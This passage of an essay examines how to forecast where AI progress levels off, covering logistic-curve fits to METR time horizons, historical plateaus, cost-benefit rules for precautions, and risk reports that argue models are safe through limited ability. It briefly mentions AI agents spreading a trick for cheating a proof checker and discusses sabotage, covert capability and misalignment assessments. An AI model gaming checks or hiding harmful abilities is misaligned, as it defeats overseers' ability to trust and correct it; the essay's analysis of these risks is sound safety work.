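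The example cluster could meet that standard in hours worked, since about 24,000 people would take ten years to do 243,000 working years of labor. It might still fall far short in ability. Genewein and colleagues use "human-level" to mean about as capable as a median person, and 58,000 median people wouldn't necessarily solve a problem that had defeated the best specialists. The argument for collectives is much stronger if AI stops at the level of a good expert.

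### What limits a collective

Some work can't be divided among copies of an AI. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish the project more than ten times as fast as one copy could. Running each copy faster would speed up the sequential part, but the chips limit how fast a copy can run. Copies also have to share what they have done, and coordinating them takes more work as the group grows.

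Identical copies may also make identical mistakes. Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time. The majority of 101 members is right about 98 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60 percent of the time, no better than a single member, if they all make the same errors. People in a company differ in training and experience, which is partly why the company is cleverer than its employees. Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear how much a group of similar models can gain in this way, and that today's groups often benefit more from working in parallel than from specialising.

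A group can spread errors as well as correct them, as the agents at the simulated mathematics conference did with the trick for cheating the proof checker. A larger group would produce more good ideas and more bad ones, and would need a reliable way to tell them apart.

The time that physical experiments take also limits how fast a collective of AI copies could make progress. A trial that follows patients for three years takes three years, however many copies work on it. The copies could design better trials and run more of them at once if there were enough patients and laboratories. The collective would therefore probably move ahead of people fastest in mathematics and software, while progress in medicine might stay much closer to its present speed.

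## Why growth data do not show where a curve will flatten

If AI is about to level off, its growth should slow first, but growth towards a low ceiling looks almost the same as growth towards a very high one until the low ceiling is close. Before then, a curve fitted to data on AI's progress is a poor substitute for estimating the limits of chips, brains and software separately, even though those estimates take a lot of work.

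### The early part of a logistic curve

The logistic curve is the usual model of growth that levels off. In it, a quantity y grows at the rate

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L),

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is much smaller than L, the bracket is almost 1 and y grows exponentially. When y reaches half the ceiling, the bracket has fallen to one half. This is the inflection point, where y is rising fastest. After it, each year adds less than the one before.

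Let x be the value the quantity would have if exponential growth never slowed. For a quantity that starts very small, solving the equation gives

y = x / (1 + x/L).

| Exponential growth, x | Logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 | Logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 4.98 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.90 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 90.9 |

One ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other, but at x = 1 the curves differ by only 9 percent. At x = 5 the difference is easy to see, but the lower curve is already a third of the way to its ceiling.

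Ordinary measurement error can easily hide a 9 percent difference. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate k from the same data, which makes the early difference harder to detect. While the logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 grows from x = 0.01 to x = 1, an exponential curve with the same starting point and a growth rate 2 percent lower reaches almost the same value.

The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* uses simulated data to test whether early points reveal a curve's ceiling. It generates 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, adds small random errors, and uses a standard program to estimate the ceiling. When all the points came from before the inflection point, the program failed to find an answer. With points reaching 88 percent of the ceiling, its estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points reaching 95 percent, from 0.90 to 1.18. The test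 is rather harsh, because the errors were larger than the earliest values. But one reader tried 10,000 early points and found that they determined the growth rate fairly well while leaving the ceiling uncertain.

That forecaster knows that the curve is logistic, but real growth may slow in some other way, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. (A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve.) In one of their examples, the bracket stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then begins to fall. Until that point the curve is purely exponential whatever the ceiling, so even unlimited, perfect data couldn't distinguish one possible ceiling from another. A company that doubles its computing power every year until it runs out of electricity would behave rather like this.

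People who fit S-curves anyway tend to place the turning point too close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly found this error when they simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves as the cases came in. The same thing happened with COVID-19. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted a peak in late October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections, but by the following year the count was at least ten times that.

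### A plateau forecast from February 2026

For AI, this argument has mostly been about the time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths and has nothing to do with growth over the years.

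*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could do tasks that take people around 110 minutes. An exponential curve fits this history very well, but as the table shows, so would the early part of a logistic curve with almost any high ceiling.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau fitted the same data at least as well as METR's exponential. They took the 15 models that METR had counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their horizons. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential.

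Ge and colleagues give little weight to this comparison, because METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons and they fitted theirs to the horizons themselves. An error of 10 percent is 0.2 minutes on a two-minute horizon and 12 minutes on a two-hour one. When the errors are squared, the second counts 3,600 times as much as the first in a fit to the horizons themselves, but the two would count equally in a fit to the logarithms. The logistic fit therefore depended almost entirely on the newest models, and only five of the 15 models came from 2025.

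The paper's inflection point would put the ceiling at tasks of roughly four hours, though the paper has little discussion of this. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models could do tasks of about two hours in the middle of 2025, when the inflection was supposed to occur.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for a plateau. They treated a model's ability as the product of its basic ability and its skill at step-by-step reasoning, each with its own S-curve. In 2024, companies began training models specifically to reason, just as gains from larger models seemed to be fading, so a new S-curve took over from the old one. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. After that, ability would level off unless someone made another breakthrough of the same size.

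This is a sensible way to think about progress, but the simplified version used in the theorem cannot produce a speed-up in percentage growth. When several S-curves of this kind are multiplied together, the percentage growth of the product is the sum of the percentage growth of its parts. Each part's percentage growth falls as it nears its ceiling, so the product's percentage growth can only fall too. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, time horizons instead sped up, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year afterwards. The full model can reproduce a speed-up, because its reasoning part switches on only for models trained to reason, but it needs more parameters to do so.

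Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, that they used more parameters than METR, and that they had no independent evidence that the two abilities multiply. They called continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint" and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves. The conference version, *Position*, adds a call for better ways of testing AI forecasts.

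Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, reproduces a chart in which the first model released after the analysis, within weeks, lands above the curve. In May, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had added harder tasks and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

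The 27-hour horizon is nearly seven times the implied ceiling, and measurement flaws probably can't explain the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) considers systematic errors in estimates of how long people take, the largest of which would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still gives almost 12 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, but METR may have used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, and that possible bias remains untested.

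The two-part model did little better. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, while actual horizons kept growing. Another breakthrough may explain the continued growth, but forecasters can't use a model to predict when growth will stop if it allows a new breakthrough whenever growth continues.

METR had already considered a logistic curve and rejected it. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's original study put the curve's inflection point far in the future. METR calls the curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and says that with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

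### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of growth curves avoids the main weakness of Ge and colleagues' fit. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the first few AI models, used it to predict the results of later ones, then added one more model and repeated this. Each curve was therefore judged on results that had not been used to fit it, mainly by its average error over the next six months. Epoch AI did this for four measures of ability, including METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth.

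For the three measures that sped up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. So Ge and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that reasoning training changed the trend in 2024, but they disagree about what should come next. Epoch AI's straight lines have fit the evidence since February much better.

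None of the eight curves Epoch AI compared levels off. They range from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, so the comparison could not have favored a plateau. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves predicted about equally well on any one measure. A straight line and a curve that reaches infinity imply very different futures, but six months of new data may not be enough to tell them apart.

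The three measures also mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

AI ability has no agreed unit, as Lewis (2026) stresses in *General capability*, so some of the shape of a growth curve comes from the scale used. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who didn't know this might see a burst of progress followed by a slowdown even if the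 AI was improving steadily. The length of tasks AI can complete has kept growing quickly past 30 minutes, where each tenfold increase is harder, so correcting for difficulty doesn't reveal a hidden plateau.

### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. METR also found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a computer scored it.

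The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, and from Google on how AI performs on the companies' own work. At 80 percent success, horizons estimated for the same models from general test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure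 and 177 times Google's. On these figures, real horizons at that success rate would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

Part of this gap comes from the estimate Naam chose. METR's 27-hour horizon in November is for 50 percent success, and the horizon for 80 percent is shorter. If β is 1 in the formula above, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter as long, or a little under seven hours. Compared with 12 minutes, that is still too long, by a factor of about 34 instead of 133.

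The gap is smaller again at 50 percent success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real work, around a tenth of METR's figure. OpenAI had announced in September that its system could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true if the agents do some long tasks well and fail at many short ones.

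Success rates on real work are also hard to interpret. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, so the success rate may stay flat while ability rises. Critics of Naam's essay have also raised the problem of impossible tasks. If no one can complete 15 percent of requests, an agent has to succeed at 94 percent of the rest (0.80/0.85) to reach 80 percent overall. A chart of its 80 percent horizon will then make it look much weaker than it is.

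Still, Naam's main point seems right. A horizon measured on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how much of a job AI can take over. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's leading models, reaches a similar conclusion, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development.

If the ratio between the two horizons stayed at 33, real work would lag METR's tasks by five doublings, or about 18 months at the present pace. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, the delay will lengthen too. But a curve can have a high or low ceiling whatever its growth rate, and four months of internal data are far too few to show which this one has.

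### Assuming that a trend will last as long again

A forecaster who can't explain a trend still has to guess how long it will last. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In one of his examples, a visitor who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, but an eruption in that time is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago.

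The rule assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let a be its age and f the fraction of its life that has passed, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least another x years if f is no more than a/(a + x), so

chance of lasting at least x more years = a / (a + x).

Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. Under this formula, the chance that it lasts at least another seven years is 7/14, or 50 percent, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. Alexander calls seven years the average remaining time, but it is the median. The average is infinite because the small chance of a very long duration raises it without limit.

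A lot depends on when the trend began.

| Trend | Approximate age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to reason | 2 years | 50% |
| Large-scale training since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| AI progress since GPT-1, by Alexander's dating | 9 years | 18% |
| Falling price of computing power | 60 years | 3% |

All four trends contribute to AI progress, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to another. Alexander admits that people choose 2019 somewhat arbitrarily.

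We also don't look at trends at random moments, which the rule requires. People started to argue about the end of AI growth after it had become spectacular and expensive, which may well be late in the trend. Forecasters also know something about what drives AI. For example, spending can't keep multiplying by 2.5 every year for another seven years without exceeding the world economy, so the part of the trend that depends on spending is likely to end sooner than the rule suggests. Alexander intends the rule only for people who reject all such evidence.

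The rule predicts when a trend will change but not whether growth will then slow down or speed up, so the 22 percent includes some chance that AI will start improving faster than its present trend. The last clear change in METR's data was to faster growth.

Even a perfect rule about dates would be little help in predicting a plateau, though, because growth is so fast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 100-fold in two years and 10 million-fold in seven. Under Alexander's rule, the trend has at most a 22 percent chance of ending in any two-year window, and the chance is highest for the next two years. So the rule gives a forecaster no grounds for confidence that growth will end within any particular hundredfold range of ability, including one around human level.

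### How forecasts of slowing have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting world events, expected much less progress than there was. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

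| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

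The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's result on fluid flow came in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of achieving a result like this by the end of 2027.

Todd blames two mistakes for many of his errors. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, in case growth returned to normal. He also misread the start of S-shaped score curves, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

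These failures are less independent than they look, because a single unexpected speed-up could have raised the scores, the horizons and the revenue, and forecasters who missed it would have been wrong about all three. Forecasts of rapid growth were also partly wrong. Progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast development, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

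Official forecasts of solar power were wrong in the same direction for much longer. Astral Codex Ten shows a chart, compiled by A. E. Hoekstra, of successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. Each edition showed new installations levelling off at about their current rate, but they kept growing. However, the agency's scenarios describe what would happen under existing policies, and governments kept adding new ones. United Nations forecasters also repeatedly expected birth rates to stabilise in countries where they kept falling.

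These examples show that a forecaster can be right that a trend must end and still be wrong for decades about when. They don't show how often forecasts of a plateau fail, because Alexander picked them for being embarrassing.

### When the ceiling was real

Growth does sometimes stop. The speed record for jet aircraft rose through several generations of engine until it reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976, and no jet has broken it since. Higher speeds were physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had already flown about twice as fast in 1967. Alexander argues that a good engineer could have worked out the engines' limit, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next kind of engine.

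Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, is a closer comparison. It rose from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate it would now be around 1,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors run at about 6. Just before this growth stopped, clock speeds were rising faster than ever, from 1 gigahertz in early 2000 to 3 by the end of 2002, so a curve fitted then would have shown acceleration. Intel expected its design to reach about 10 gigahertz.

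Clock speeds leveled off because of the same leaking current that now limits how little energy a chip can use. For decades engineers could raise clock speeds because smaller transistors needed less voltage. Once leakage stopped them from lowering the voltage much further, doubling the clock speed meant roughly doubling the heat, and a chip can get rid of only a limited amount. An engineer who knew how fast leakage was growing could have forecast the leveling off, at least roughly, without using the history of clock speeds.

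Total computing power kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising, because designers put more processors on each chip. A correct forecast of the ceiling for clock speed would therefore have been a poor guide to the ceiling for computing, and a worse one for AI, which runs particularly well on many processors at once.

Epidemics also have a ceiling that early case counts don't show. As *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out, a disease can't infect more people than there are in the population. In an idealised population, an epidemic starts to shrink once a fraction 1 − 1/R of people are immune, where R is the number of people each patient would infect if nobody were immune. If R is 3, this fraction is two-thirds. The date of the turning point is still hard to predict, because it depends on how people meet and how they change their behaviour.

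Even when forecasters know what will make a curve flatten, they can measure it wrongly. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert estimated how much oil the United States could ever extract and correctly predicted that its output would peak around 1970. He also predicted that world output would peak between 1985 and 2000, but Sandberg and colleagues note that it kept rising long afterwards. American output passed its 1970 peak in 2018, because new drilling methods reached oil that earlier estimates had left out.

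The successful forecasters had found what growth was using up and could measure how much of it was left. For AI, the nearest equivalents are estimates of how large a training run the available power, chips and money will allow. Dettmers's prediction about chips at least names a limiting cause that people can check. But these estimates give a ceiling in FLOP, which still has to be compared with the uncertain number of FLOP needed to match human ability. Forecasting an epidemic doesn't require this extra step, because the size of the population directly limits how many people can be infected.

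In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown based on a cause of the recent growth. It attributed some of the rapid growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which had started as a small share of developers' computing and could therefore grow much faster than the total. Once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share, it could grow only about as fast as the total, so horizon growth was forecast to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That hadn't happened by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, but the forecast period runs through 2027. If growth returns to threefold a year, a 27-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in four years instead of two.

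## Planning when the ceiling is unknown

Some preparations for AI well above human level take years, so governments and companies have to decide now how much to spend on them, before they know where AI will level off. AI may level off below that, leaving them with precautions they didn't need.

Let p be the chance that AI passes the level at which the precautions would matter, L the loss they would avert if it does, and c their cost. Preparing pays on average when

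p × L > c.

If c is 1 and L is 50, the break-even chance is 1/50, or 2 percent. A planner who puts the chance at 10 percent would spend 1 to avert an expected loss of 5. The planner can do this while still thinking AI will probably stop improving earlier, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

To reject these precautions, a planner has to be more than 98 percent sure that AI will stop short. Present estimates of the ceiling and the human requirement can't justify that confidence. If the best guess is that they are equal, and the spread is 2.5 orders of magnitude, there is a 21 percent chance that hardware will allow more than 100 times the compute needed for human-level AI. Some forecasters are far more doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2043 a 0.4 percent chance, and at that probability the precautions would be worth taking only if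 L were more than 250 times their cost.

### When preparing doesn't pay

L is the loss that the precautions prevent, which may be much smaller than the total loss from the disaster. If the disaster would cause a loss of 500 and the precautions prevent a tenth of that, L is 50. If they prevent only a thousandth, L is 0.5, and spending 1 on them is a mistake even if AI is certain to pass the level.

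Precautions can also do harm if AI stops earlier. With H for that harm, preparing pays when

p × L > c + (1 − p) × H,

which puts the break-even chance at (c + H)/(L + H). The numbers in this table are invented.

| Precaution | Cost, c | Loss averted, L | Harm if not needed, H | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and effective | 1 | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| Cheap and effective, with side effects | 1 | 50 | 5 | 11% |
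| Cheap and mostly ineffective | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Severe restrictions | 10 | 50 | 30 | 50% |
| Cheap and nearly useless | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Never pays |

Uncertainty about the ceiling justifies some precautions but not others. A planner who accepts the 21 percent figure should take the cheap and effective precautions, even if they have side effects, and reject everything else in the table. If new evidence raised the chance to 60 percent, the severe restrictions would also be worthwhile.

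The rule also assumes that the money would otherwise produce no benefit. If the best alternative use returns 3 for every 1 spent, precautions have to return more than that, and the break-even chance for the cheap and effective ones rises from 2 to 6 percent.

### If AI turns out to be a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a detailed case against planning around superintelligence in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In Genewein and colleagues' summary, AI could have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they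 work. The proofs of 2026 don't refute this view, since it is mostly about how fast AI spreads through the economy, and AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or output.

If they are right, severe restrictions would do a lot of harm. A government that feared superintelligence might allow only a few licensed companies to build advanced models. Those companies would gain power over everyone who depends on them, and a flaw in one model could affect millions of users who had no alternative. Outsiders would also find it harder to study the models and build defences.

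Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm from any source and recover from it. They favour measures such as reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and building technical expertise in government. These would be useful at almost any level of AI capability, so they are worth paying for even if p is very small. If a measure costs 1 and brings benefits worth 1 whether or not AI passes human level, its break-even chance is zero.

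Resilience works best against harms that are small enough to survive and frequent enough to learn from. It helps much less if one disaster is too large to recover from, or if new dangers arrive faster than people can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress the second problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they imagine a century of technological progress squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the government would have taken a very different and much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

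Both pairs worry about concentrated power, though they disagree about how far AI will go. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and they want many parties to keep access to the best AI. A plan to confine advanced AI to a single guarded project would therefore have a large H for both.

Planning for future AI can also distract people from harm that is already possible. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, which means AI acting on aims its developers didn't intend, and most news coverage led with this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the more serious disclosure was that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon hadn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Turning on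 an existing filter takes very little effort and doesn't depend on any forecast of the ceiling.

### Whether a large loss can justify anything

An obvious objection is that the rule seems to justify any precaution if L is large enough. If p is one in a million and L is 10 million, p × L is 10, so the rule recommends any precaution that costs less than 10. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion in a case like this, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough disaster could use the rule to demand any amount of money.

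The objection is right about such cases, but a planner can guard against them by setting an upper limit on L. At a chance of 21 percent, preparing is worthwhile if L is only about five times the cost, so the argument doesn't depend on a loss as large as the end of the world. A planner should give very little weight to a proposal that makes sense only if L is in the millions.

Someone who includes the chance of a permanent catastrophe from uncontrolled AI should also include the chance that a government never gives up the emergency powers it took to prevent one. If L and H are both 1,000 and c is 1, the break-even chance is about 50 percent, and it stays at about 50 percent if L and H both rise to a million.

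L, the harm from being unprepared, is still hard to estimate. Two planners who agree about chips and brains can have estimates that differ by a factor of 100. But they will often make the same decision about cheap precautions, because both estimates are well above break-even.

### Safety arguments that rest on limited ability

AI companies already make plans that depend on what AI can currently do. A company can argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, because it doesn't try to, or because people would stop it if it tried. The first argument is often the easiest to support, because giving the model hard tasks and seeing whether it fails is simpler than finding out what it would do with no sign that it was being watched.

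While a model is weak, this argument can also hide problems with the other two. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance that it would try if it could, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05 percent. If the next model is certainly capable and nothing else changes, the risk is 5 percent, a hundred times as high. The aims and safeguards were never good enough to protect anyone from a capable model, but the risk stayed low because the first model was probably too weak to cause a catastrophe.

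Anthropic's risk reports have relied on its models' limited abilities from the start. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, partly because Claude Opus 4 lacked the necessary abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on those limits.

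Anthropic's February 2026 report made a similar argument about a different danger, that AI might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. Opus 4.6 turned out not to be that capable, but if it had been, evidence that appeared after release would have come too late.

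By June, a quick test using METR's 38 hardest software tasks had failed to find an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic for that judgment. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities can therefore fail before the model becomes dangerous, because nobody can show any longer that it lacks them.

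In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic began its case on misalignment by claiming that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also made claims about the models' aims and its own safeguards. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report.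 Anthropic could have blocked the review but didn't remove anything from it.

METR's conclusion was reasonable for the models it covered, but it stops being valid as models improve. Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its case. The argument that AI is safe because it is unable to do serious harm could hold for decades if AI levelled off just below the dangerous level. A company that relies on this argument and has nothing to replace it with is therefore betting on a low ceiling, even if no one there has forecast one.

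### Why the work has to start early

Suppose a new safeguard takes 18 months to build and test. AI's time horizon on METR's tasks has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times before the safeguard was ready, a 32-fold increase. A horizon of 27 hours would become 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

If a company needs the safeguard by the time the horizon reaches 1,000 hours, it has to start when the horizon is about 31 hours (1,000/32), when the danger may still look remote. If growth were half as fast, the horizon would increase only 5.7-fold in 18 months, and the company could wait until the horizon was about 177 hours. These horizons overstate what AI can do in real jobs, so the right threshold on METR's scale may be much higher than 1,000 hours. The company could then start later, but it would still need to start 18 months before AI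 reached the threshold.

It also takes time to notice that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review of its section on automated research was published on 5 November. At the recent pace, the time horizon would have doubled in those sixteen weeks. If a company always learns about its models' abilities one doubling late, it must set its starting point at 1/64 of the dangerous level instead of 1/32.

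Institutions can add delays. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the committee that advised the US drug regulator on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine met almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The delay occurred even though everyone recognised the emergency and the rules were already in place. Writing a new law or negotiating a treaty usually takes far longer.

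A planner may still prefer to wait, since waiting avoids paying for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Take a 10 percent chance that AI passes the level, with c at 1 and L at 50. Preparing now gains 4 on average (0.10 × 50 − 1). If the planner waits until AI has passed the level, the cost arises only one time in ten, but late precautions avert only a share s of the loss. The average gain is then

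0.10 × (50s − 1) = 5s − 0.1.

This is more than 4 only if s is above 0.82. Waiting therefore makes sense for a precaution that people can put in place quickly, such as switching off a product, but not for one that needs 18 months of research.

### Setting triggers in advance

A planner can choose a measurable warning sign in advance and decide what to do when it appears, rather than doing everything now or waiting for the danger to arrive. Many AI developers already do something like this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some have published frameworks that list the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical knowledge make and use biological or nuclear weapons.

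Triggers, which start measures only if AI reaches a certain level, work well when the ceiling is unknown because nobody has to agree on a forecast. Someone who expects AI to level off next year can accept expensive measures because they expect never to pay for them, and people who expect rapid progress get a promise that the measures will start in time.

But developers can pass a trigger without noticing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had more access this time, including a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. A threshold is too vague to trigger action on time if outside experts with that much information can say only that it was plausibly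 crossed.

One remedy is to act on less proof. A company could start work on safeguards once there is a 20 percent chance that a model has crossed the line, and delay a release, which is more costly, only on stronger evidence. There would be some false alarms, but starting work on safeguards is fairly cheap. METR's review of the February report also recommended using evidence that gives earlier warning. It pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely, so a company that watches only for full automation may react too late.

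A company can also change the plan when a trigger becomes inconvenient. In a dispute described in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning commitments in the third version of its safety policy. The company had committed to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that risks were under control, even if other companies didn't do the same. Dario Amodei, the company's head, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

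Amodei has a point, because a trigger chosen years ago may measure the wrong thing. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that AI advances through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning and other methods. A rigid rule would have stayed tied to pretraining. But if a company can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes a burden, other people can't rely on it. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would allow some flexibility without leaving the decision to the company bound by the commitment.

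### A plan for several ceilings

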